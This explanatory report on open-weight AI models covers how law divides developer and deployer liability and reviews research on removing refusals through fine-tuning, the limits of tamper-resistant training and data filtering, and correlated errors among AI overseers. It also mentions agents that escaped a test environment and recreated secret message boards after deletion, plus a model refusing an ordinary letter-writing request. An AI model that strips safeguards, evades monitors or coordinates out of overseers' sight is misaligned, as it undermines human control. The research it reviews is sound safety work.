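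A ban on one site may also just move the files to another. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised on Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. The ban made the models harder to find for a while.

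### What European law asks of developers

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some of the duties that Article 53 places on companies that supply general-purpose models, but not if the model carries "systemic risk" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can also designate a model as carrying it.

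| Developer's duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Evaluate and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Not required | Required |

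A company that publishes a model's weights can claim the exemption only if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out limits such as a cap on the number of users or a separate licence for commercial use, though they allow narrow restrictions that protect public safety. Apache 2.0 and the MIT licence should therefore qualify. Meta's Llama licences, which have a threshold of 700 million users, and Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably don't.

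The exemption removes the duty to tell other companies what a model can and can't do, even though a deployer that has taken over the safety work needs this information. Lawmakers reasoned that publishing a model already makes it transparent. That is true of the weights, but they don't come with test results, and several of the model cards described earlier have none.

Under the law, someone who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one. The guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the computing used to train the original. A modifier who exceeds it takes on a provider's duties, but only for the modification. This spares small companies a lot of paperwork. But the threshold depends on how much computing a change uses and ignores the change's effect, and removing a model's refusals takes very little computing.

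### A hospital's medicines assistant

Suppose a Belgian hospital fine-tunes gpt-oss-120b on its own leaflets and discharge letters, and offers it to patients at home who have questions about their medicines. A patient taking warfarin, a blood thinner, asks about ibuprofen and gets the reply that it is safe. The combination can cause serious bleeding, and the patient ends up back in hospital.

The hospital has not become the provider of a new general-purpose model, because its fine-tuning used far less than a third of the computing time of the original training. OpenAI's training run took 2.1 million chip-hours, while a week of fine-tuning on eight similar chips takes 1,344, or about 0.06% as much. At typical efficiency, OpenAI's run comes to roughly 3 × 10^24 calculations, which is below the threshold for systemic risk, so OpenAI can probably rely on the exemption. It must still give the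 public a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, but the Act doesn't require it to give the hospital any technical information.

However, the hospital is the provider of an AI system, because it built the assistant and put it into service under its own name. It is also the deployer. The assistant must tell patients that they are talking to a machine. Because it gives advice about an individual's treatment, it is probably also a medical device that an outside body has to assess, and the Act classes such devices as high-risk. If so, the hospital must manage risks, check its training data, keep logs, arrange human oversight and show that the system is accurate. Publishing the assistant as open source would not remove these duties, because the Act's separate exemption for open-source systems excludes high-risk ones.

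Medical-device law, however, lets hospitals make some devices for their own use without an outside assessment, so a lawyer could argue that an assistant made this way isn't high-risk. The Act as adopted also doesn't apply its high-risk duties to medical devices until August 2027, and in 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to August 2028. So in December 2026 the hospital answers mainly to medical-device law, which already requires it to show that the assistant is safe.

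The AI Act provides for fines and orders, not compensation, so the patient would have to sue under national law, most likely for negligent care. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may offer another route for products put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. Someone who substantially modifies a product can also count as its manufacturer. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and a court would have to decide whether that exemption covers a free release by a company like OpenAI. It would also have to decide whether the bad advice came from OpenAI's training or the hospital's. If the hospital pays, it will struggle to recover the money from OpenAI, because the Apache 2.0 license disclaims any warranty.

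For advice about ibuprofen, European law comes fairly close to Mensch's view that the application maker is responsible. It departs from that view for the most capable models, whose developers must assess systemic risks even if they publish the weights. Under the EU's code of practice, these risks include loss of control.

### China

Chinese rules also place most duties on whoever runs a service. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China, including through a programming interface. They exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public as a service. DeepSeek therefore has duties for its own chatbot, and so does a company that builds a public chatbot on DeepSeek's weights. It is less clear whether the measures cover publishing the weights.

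The AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance and not law, deals with open models more directly. A Chinese standards committee issued the first version in September 2024, and new versions followed in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 version warns that flaws in an open base model can spread to the models built on it, and that criminals can use open models to train malicious ones.

Observers have expected tighter control since DeepSeek released R1. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that they have long predicted a forced move to closed models, but that developers have kept releasing open ones.

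### The United States

No US federal law divides responsibility between the developer of an open-weight model and its deployers. Injured people rely on ordinary state law about negligence and defective products, which courts have only begun to apply to AI.

Members of Congress have proposed both increasing and reducing developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, so people could sue a developer over a defective design or a missing warning. A deployer that substantially modified or deliberately misused a system would be liable as if it were the developer. The RISE Act, which Republican Cynthia Lummis introduced three months earlier, would protect developers from many lawsuits when a professional such as a doctor uses their system, if the developers publish certain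 information about it.

A newer draft, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Such actions are closer to misalignment than to bad advice, and could include an agent breaking into another company's systems during a test. The draft has one Republican backer.

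None of these proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. If the current Congress doesn't pass the two Senate bills before the new one meets in January 2027, they will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

For open-weight models, much would depend on what counts as a substantial modification. The Belgian hospital's week of training used a tiny fraction of the computing that went into the original model, but it changed what the assistant was for and may have changed how it behaved. Responsibility would stay with the developer if a court judged the modification by the computing used, but even a short run of fine-tuning could shift it to the hospital if the court judged by the change in behaviour.

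## How much of the original safety training survives release?

The Belgian hospital fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to teach it about medicines. This may have weakened the refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model, even if nobody at the hospital intended or noticed it. People can also remove the refusals deliberately, usually at little cost.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to give answers like the examples it is tuned on, and nothing in the process preserves its refusals. If every example is a helpful answer, the model becomes more likely to answer requests in general, including ones it used to refuse.

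Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on very few examples can undo safety training. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune on OpenAI's servers. They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. Ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful request, although developers typically use thousands or millions of examples for safety training. Another ten examples with no openly toxic content had much the same effect, so a company can't rely on screening its customers' training data.

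The hospital should worry more about a third experiment, in which the researchers fine-tuned models on popular public datasets of ordinary, helpful answers. The models still became less safe, though less so than in the other experiments. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget its safety training as it learns a new task, or that training for helpfulness may work against training for harmlessness. They give the example of a chatbot for high-school students whose maker trusts the original model's alignment and takes no further precautions. A deployer in that position needs to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, because the developer's results apply only to the original model.

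Refusals are easy to remove partly because developers usually add them by fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and mostly adds a thin "wrapper" over them. A model that refuses to discuss a pathogen therefore still has whatever it learned about it in pre-training, and a little more training can bring that knowledge back into use.

### The safety gap

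*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more dangerous a model becomes without its refusals. It covers Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

A direct test would need real questions about building weapons, along with expert answers, and publishing these would be dangerous. The researchers instead combined two safer measurements. The first was a model's accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which has nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on related science. The second was the share of openly dangerous requests that the model complied with:

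effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Removing the refusals barely changed accuracy on the biology questions, which stayed at about 55% for the smallest Llama model and 85% for the largest. Compliance rose from under 5% for most models to as much as 95%.

Suppose both of those Llama models comply with 5% of requests before their safety training is removed and 95% after. The small model's score rises from 0.03 to 0.52, and the large model's from 0.04 to 0.81. A test of the released versions would show almost no difference between them, even though the large one is much more dangerous after the removal.

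The formula is crude. Guessing gets a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so a model with no relevant knowledge that always complies would score 0.25. The study also covers only two model families. The general pattern is more convincing than the exact scores, because it depends only on larger models having more knowledge and on refusals being removable at every size.

Removing a model's safety training can make it worse at other things, but that won't necessarily deter an attacker. One method lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Another left quality almost unchanged.

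### Training a model to resist changes

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards hard to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) proposed a method called TAR. It first scrambles the model's internal representation of a dangerous subject, so that the model answers questions about it no better than by guessing. It then simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives them.

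Researchers test durability by attacking a protected model with fine-tuning, then checking whether the dangerous knowledge or behaviour has returned. They often measure the attack in steps, each one an adjustment of the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues tried 28 attacks and reported that TAR could withstand up to 5,000 steps. In its developers' tests, a model protected with another method, RepNoise, still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

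The claims for TAR and RepNoise were too optimistic. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the original attacks on the published models five times each, varying random choices such as the order of the examples. The original results fell within the range it found, but other runs of the attacks were much more successful. In the best runs against TAR, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions recovered to more than 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. At some settings, the best runs against RepNoise made the model about as harmful as one with no defence. An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so an average or a single run is weak evidence of security.

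Small changes to the attacks made them succeed more consistently. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that one type of attack largely broke TAR, but did not emphasise this in their claims.

The wording of the test mattered as well. TAR's first version got about 25% of the biology questions right in the standard format, which is what guessing would produce. When the researchers put the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format, it got more than 45% right, so it had kept some of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost. Tamirisa and colleagues released a second version that no longer had this weakness, but it often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It was also worse at much else:

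| Test | Llama 3 8B | Second version of TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, correct | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics, correct | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming, correct | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 18.8% |

Few deployers would choose a model that had lost most of its mathematical ability. The last two rows show another drawback for a safety method, since protecting the model against one kind of misuse made it more likely to help with others.

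Qi, Wei and colleagues compare a good durability claim to the rating on a household safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open. A safeguard that survived only harmless fine-tuning would fail against a determined attacker but still be useful to the hospital.

Casper and colleagues report that the best methods have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning in independent tests. They add that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

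### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If it is hard to make a finished model forget something, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all of the text, and for the others they first removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

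The filter used a list of technical terms and flagged any document containing at least two of them. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. For the final phase of training, a looser version sent flagged documents to a classifier, which restored many harmless ones and reduced the share removed in that phase from about 9% to 5%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

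The researchers then had to find out what the models knew, which was difficult because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. They therefore made one test from 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the choices alone, and another in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance, with no apparent loss of general ability. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology text, more than ten times what the best earlier methods could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, another method, which disrupts how a finished model processes a dangerous subject.

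O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run more. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. They think a shortage of good training material may be the greater obstacle to attackers. The WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to obtain. The researchers did not test how much of this material an attacker would need.

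Filtering works much less well when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put them to models with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because a model can use facts in its prompt that it never learned in training. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

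O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, since a person who can find the right paper could read it without help. This argument is more persuasive for a simple fact than for a long project. Human experts are better than novices at finding and using technical papers, and Casper and colleagues point out that nobody had tested whether large models that know a field have the same advantage over those that don't. The answer matters for agents, which often have web access.

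The experiment also used models that were small by the standards of current releases, and Muse Spark Open has more than a hundred times as many parameters. The test models had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size. Larger models might need stricter filtering, or might infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. *Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that filtering can make knowledge hard to restore, but weak evidence about how well filtering would work on frontier models.

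### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous others could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They played this role using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

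The researchers easily removed the model's refusals. The altered model refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The researchers then trained versions of the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

The released model scored zero on a set of written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. The altered version scored above the human expert baseline of 20%, but was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was slightly better than o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, on one of four biology tests and worse on the other three. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the altered version and o3 performed about equally.

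The original model refused none of the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Extra training produced at most a small improvement, and no version succeeded at any simulated network attack without hints.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold, and Wallace and colleagues found that some existing open models were close to gpt-oss in biology. They concluded that the release might add a little biological risk but would not greatly advance what open models could do. If anything, the comparison overstated the added risk, because they did not give the other open models the same hostile training.

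This was a reasonable basis for releasing gpt-oss, but it depended on the model's limited abilities. Its safeguards had failed the test almost completely. The same argument can't justify releasing a much stronger model such as Kimi K3, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High threshold. They also warned that a series of releases could raise the total danger even if each one added little.

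The study's results on filtering are also discouraging. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained without that reduction. Halving a dataset may leave plenty of examples to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject entirely. Casper and colleagues take the two results to mean that filtering can work, but that its success may depend heavily on the details.

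### The field in 2026

When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing the effects of hostile fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since done such tests on Inkling. These tests are still far from routine. DeepSeek's long safety report on R1, for example, covered jailbreaks but not changes to the weights.

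Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, including how to make safeguards last, release models in stages and trace altered copies. Filtering training data seems to work best for whole fields of science or engineering. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and simple tendencies such as toxicity, and it may be a poor fit for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

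Drawing on several 2026 reviews, Tse and colleagues similarly describe filtering as one of the most durable defences available. They cite the *International AI Safety Report* for the view that tamper-resistant training is promising but hard to make robust. They also cite the *Singapore Consensus* among the reviews that call for urgent work to address the misuse of powerful models while keeping the benefits of openness.

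Some newer ideas would avoid giving everyone the whole model. A developer could train dangerous abilities into separate modules and withhold those modules at release, or encrypt the weights so that they run only with permission. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have shown that separate modules work only at small scale, and nobody has shown that the encryption works in a frontier model. A developer can also delay full release while others test the model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

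Even a model that resists fine-tuning may not be secure. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that tests focused on fine-tuning miss easier attacks that don't change the weights. Attackers' tools are also improving. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, points out that if an AI model can do the engineering needed to defeat a safeguard, the safeguard can do little more than make the attack harder.

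### Facts and aims

Nearly all of these experiments are about misuse. OpenAI's study left out self-improvement, the third risk its safety framework tracked, because gpt-oss was not close to the threshold. None of the experiments tests whether a model will keep pursuing the right aims as it becomes more capable.

Filtering may not transfer well to that problem. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that removing toxic text from training data sometimes makes models easier to provoke, which seems to conflict with their own success in filtering biology text. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while toxicity, compliance with harmful requests and adherence to a set of principles are general tendencies that don't depend on such facts. This hypothesis is not established, but it makes sense. A developer can remove papers on modifying viruses, but there is no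 similar set of documents whose removal would make an agent report its failed tests honestly.

Filtering could still limit the harm from a misaligned model. A model that lacks the knowledge to make a pathogen can't use that knowledge for its own ends or provide it to a terrorist, at least until it finds the information elsewhere.

The findings on accidental damage are more relevant to misalignment. Dombrowski and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a narrow task made models misaligned much more broadly. Ordinary fine-tuning might also weaken an agent's habit of asking before it does something irreversible, a habit Meta tested for in Muse Glimmer. The studies of harmless fine-tuning measured refusals and dangerous knowledge, so they don't show whether this happens. Someone could find out by running the same agent tests before and after a deployer's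 normal training.

A safeguard too weak to stop an attacker might be strong enough to keep an honest deployer from accidentally undoing a model's good conduct. But a method that makes training last would also preserve any mistakes in that training. If a developer gave a very capable model the wrong aims, tamper resistance could make them harder for anyone downstream to correct.

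## Does wide distribution make scalable alignment unnecessary?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks society can be safe without perfecting any one model's aims. He proposes giving everyone powerful AI, so that people and their agents keep one another in check. Supporters of open release give two other reasons why scalable alignment may be unnecessary. They expect outsiders who have a model's weights to find and fix its faults, and Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's leading AI scientist, doubts that language models will ever become superhuman.

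### The balance-of-power argument

Zuckerberg calls balance of power "the foundation of safety" in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published on 10 August 2026, the day it released Muse Glimmer. He rejects the goal of building a single benevolent superintelligence, partly because he thinks no technology can align with everyone's conflicting values.

Zuckerberg relies on thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, he expects that courts would be fairer than they are today. One person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, people would use them to find and fix weaknesses.

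The argument has five premises:

1. The gravest danger is that a few people, companies or governments, or an AI system itself, will control superintelligence.
2. People and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check.
3. Agents that serve different owners would do the same, especially if several laboratories built models with different values.
4. People won't adopt agents they distrust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers must have solved alignment with individuals' interests.
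5. People can keep control of most of the world's computing power, so no self-improving AI system will overpower the rest.

Zuckerberg concludes that wide distribution should be enough for "a positive and safe future".

He writes that "solving alignment is required" before billions of people will adopt personal agents, and promises that Meta will focus heavily on it. He defines alignment as helping each person achieve their own goals, and complains that a leading model refused to help write a letter to a school's prospective parents because it considered standardised testing unethical. He also wants laboratories to monitor the objectives of any self-improving system, check that they can still control it, and coordinate if they see signs of harm. He doesn't say how they would do this with a system more capable than they are.

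### Would competing agents check one another?

The courtroom example leaves out the judge. Two well-matched lawyers help a court reach a fair decision if the judge can tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive. If both lawyers were far more capable than the judge, the more persuasive one might win regardless of the facts. Debate, the oversight method that also relies on a human judge, has the same weakness. The lawyers might also be unevenly matched. Zuckerberg plans to offer free agents and auction extra computing power, so a richer litigant could buy more preparation.

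Agents also need to make different mistakes. Suppose that five AI overseers watch for dangerous behaviour, and each has a probability of 0.1 of carrying a fault that makes it miss a particular danger. If the faults are independent, the probability that all five have one is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

If five overseers each fail in one case out of ten, and their failures are independent, all five fail together in one case out of 100,000. If the overseers are copies of one model, they share the same faults, so all five fail together in one case out of ten and the four extra copies add no protection.

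Overseers from different developers would fall in between, but even a small chance of a shared flaw removes most of the benefit of having several. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a flaw that makes all five fail, perhaps because they learned from the same data, and the rest of each overseer's risk is independent. All five would then fail about once in 100 cases, a thousand times as often as if they were fully independent, and adding five more overseers would hardly change that.

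Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models from five families. In one set of tests, they applied simple classifiers to each model's internal activity to detect whether it treated a claim as true. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If each model has a 10% error rate, the formula implies that both models will be wrong on 4.2% of false claims when they come from the same family and 3.3% when they don't, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

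Mixing families made even less difference in practice. Pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, and mixed pairs accepted 8.9%. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. Independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

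effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same sort could never raise that total above about 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8.

The problem may get worse as models improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

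People seem to be more independent of one another than AI models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Zuckerberg could therefore be right that rival people and institutions check one another but wrong to expect their AI agents to do the same.

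These studies measured mistakes in answering questions and did not test whether models share aims. Two agents could misunderstand the same law and still compete for rival owners. But developers who train on one another's models may pass on more than factual errors. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg defends distillation as a way for models to learn from one another. He wants laboratories to build models with different values, but widespread distillation would probably make models more alike.

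Agents might also cooperate. *Superintelligence is a dragon*, an article in Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer, reports that the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July had coordinated on secret message boards. When OpenAI deleted the boards, the agents created them again. These agents all belonged to one company, so the incident is weak evidence about how agents with rival owners would behave. But it shows that putting several agents together doesn't guarantee that any of them will stop the others.

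### Adoption as proof of alignment

A personal agent that reliably serves its owner is aligned. Zuckerberg accepts this, so his plan depends on alignment research succeeding. He then treats adoption by billions of people as evidence that the research has succeeded.

People often adopt products that don't serve their interests. Billions of people use Meta's social networks, yet Platformer notes that New Mexico has designated the company a public nuisance over the dangers its platforms pose to children. Flattery can make an agent more appealing. OpenAI already had a huge audience when it released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, so the size of that audience was not evidence that the model served its users well.

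User scrutiny works best when people can see what went wrong. Zuckerberg's agent plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake, and they will soon notice if one is bad. Someone whose agent manages a pension for 20 years may never discover that it slightly favoured the wrong investments. Having a billion other users wouldn't help if none of them could detect the problem either. Competition for users gives developers a good reason to work on alignment, but they would still need a way to supervise decisions that nobody understands.

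Even an agent perfectly loyal to its owner could be dangerous. In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026), Roy Austin, formerly Meta's vice president of civil rights, asks what happens if the owner values bullying or wants to oppress a whole community. He adds that Meta's open models don't have to meet even the weakened standards that apply on its social networks. Zuckerberg wants "important legal and safety boundaries" on agents, but somebody has to choose them, and an owner with the weights may be able to remove them.

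### How much computing power would people need to control?

Zuckerberg discusses losing control most directly when he considers recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable and uses its new abilities to improve further. He warns that such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. It could then outmatch everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's computing power. He proposes that Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies keep the "significant majority" of computing power working on goals set by people.

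A majority of the world's computing power might be far too little by his own figure. Suppose people direct 90 of the world's 100 units of computing power and a self-improving system directs the other 10. If the system is 100 times as efficient, its 10 units do as much work as 1,000 ordinary ones, so it has about 92% of the world's effective computing power. People would have to direct just over 99 of the 100 units to match it.

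The calculation assumes that nobody else gets the efficiency gains. Zuckerberg says companies copy AI innovations within months. If everyone could use the same methods, a majority would be enough. But a system that keeps improving might advance a lot in a few months, and a system pursuing its own goals would have little reason to publish its methods.

Laboratories would also have to keep to the limit. Zuckerberg himself says that any laboratory that doesn't devote a substantial share of its computing power to self-improvement will fall behind, so each has a motive to exceed the agreed share. The limit would apply whether or not a laboratory publishes its weights, so any protection it gave wouldn't come from wide distribution.

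Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, repeated the proposal in November 2026. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, also reports that Wang could hardly imagine people staying in control if self-improvement had no limits, or controlling a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. He made no exception for a world in which everyone has such a system.

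### Will outsiders find and fix the faults?

LeCun argued in a July 2025 conversation with Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic* that open-source software has historically been safer because more people examine it and fix its bugs sooner (Digital Watch, *Steering the future of AI*, 2025). He added that researchers find it very hard to assess an AI system unless they can run and modify it themselves.

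Plenty of research supports his second point. Because the models were published, Qi, Wei and colleagues could attack them and show that tamper-resistant training was weaker than its developers had reported. Gorbett and colleagues needed the weights to read what was happening inside the models they studied.

They also used open models to study a central problem in scalable oversight, how to detect errors when nobody knows the right answer. Their method gives two models a pair of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and a person can tell this without knowing arithmetic.

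The method misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models share 10 errors across 100 pairs, and the test reveals six. The researchers then trained a detector to find the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.82 on familiar data but between 0.64 and 0.66 on unfamiliar datasets.

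This is useful alignment research, and far fewer people could do it if every developer kept its weights private. It is also evidence that the research is still needed. Outside scrutiny may speed up the work, but someone still has to find a solution.

The comparison with software is less convincing for fixing faults. A programmer who finds a bug can often change a few lines of code and send users the update. A language model has no single line that makes it flatter people or ignore its instructions, so researchers may find such behaviour without knowing how to remove it. Even if they can, people who have the old weights may never install the better version.

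Thompson asked LeCun for evidence that open release had made AI safer. LeCun pointed to the record of open-source software and the number of academic safety studies. He didn't give an example of outsiders repairing a dangerous fault in a model.

### What if language models never become superhuman?

LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for seven years (Fortune, 2025), told TIME in January 2024 that language models "can't really reason" and are "not a path towards human-level intelligence". If he is right, methods for supervising superhuman language models will never be needed.

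LeCun has not softened this view since leaving Meta in November 2025 to start his own company. He has called the industry's expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). In October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026).

His claim about reasoning now looks wrong. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

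Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, points out that Alpöge guided the work for months and argues that current AI could not have done it alone. That is a good reason not to give Claude all the credit, but it doesn't show that the model can't reason. According to Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, LeCun remarked that an AI that still can't drive is an odd sort of superintelligence. In 2025, he had described mathematics, and perhaps coding, as special cases because people work through them in writing. His doubts about how well language models understand the physical world may therefore still be justified.

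But a system can be difficult to supervise even if it can't drive a car. Nobody could check the proof's 17 million lines by reading them, but mathematicians can trust it because a simpler program can verify it. No comparable program can verify that an agent's business plan serves its owner, so an agent with Claude's mathematical skill and no physical understanding could still produce work that its owner can't judge.

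In the 2025 conversation, LeCun said he had "no doubt" that machines would eventually match or surpass people in nearly every field, possibly within a decade, but that they would need a different design. He expected engineers to build these systems so that they could pursue only the objectives people gave them, within guardrails. He acknowledged that designing the objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem".

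In Digital Watch's transcript, he also compares the risk of harm from AI to the risk that a passenger's next jetliner will explode. He says the jetliner risk is tiny because engineers have spent decades making aircraft reliable. By that reasoning, AI will become safe because people do the necessary research, which is an argument for alignment work.

LeCun's position also conflicts with Zuckerberg's. Fortune (2026) reports that LeCun's doubts about language models made him unpopular at Meta, where Zuckerberg wanted superintelligence. A supporter of open release could start with LeCun's argument and rely on the balance of power if he turns out to be wrong. But the balance would then have to work against systems that he thought language models could never become.

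### Concentrated power, misuse and misalignment

Distribution offers the most protection against concentrated power. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg said he was more worried about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others were discussing. Newton, one of his harshest critics, agrees that concentrated AI power "really is terrifying". A company that alone controlled the best AI could exploit its customers or help a government suppress dissent, and a perfectly obedient model would make this easier.

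Open weights help much more than free accounts on a company's servers, because people can run an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Shimabukuro (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who supports decentralised AI, as calling Zuckerberg's vision "home ownership in a company town". Goertzel means that a balance of power among a system's users doesn't give them power over the system itself. Meta has also kept the more advanced Muse Wonder to itself. Austin notes that a third of the world's people have no internet connection, so access would be unequal in any case.

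The effect of wide distribution on misuse depends on whether defenders can respond in time. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same models as attackers to find and repair weaknesses. Zuckerberg says Hugging Face used widely available open models in this way after a security incident. In biology, an attacker might release a disease long before anyone could develop and distribute a vaccine. Zuckerberg proposes tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments, and says society should adjust its strategy if examples of harm begin to appear.

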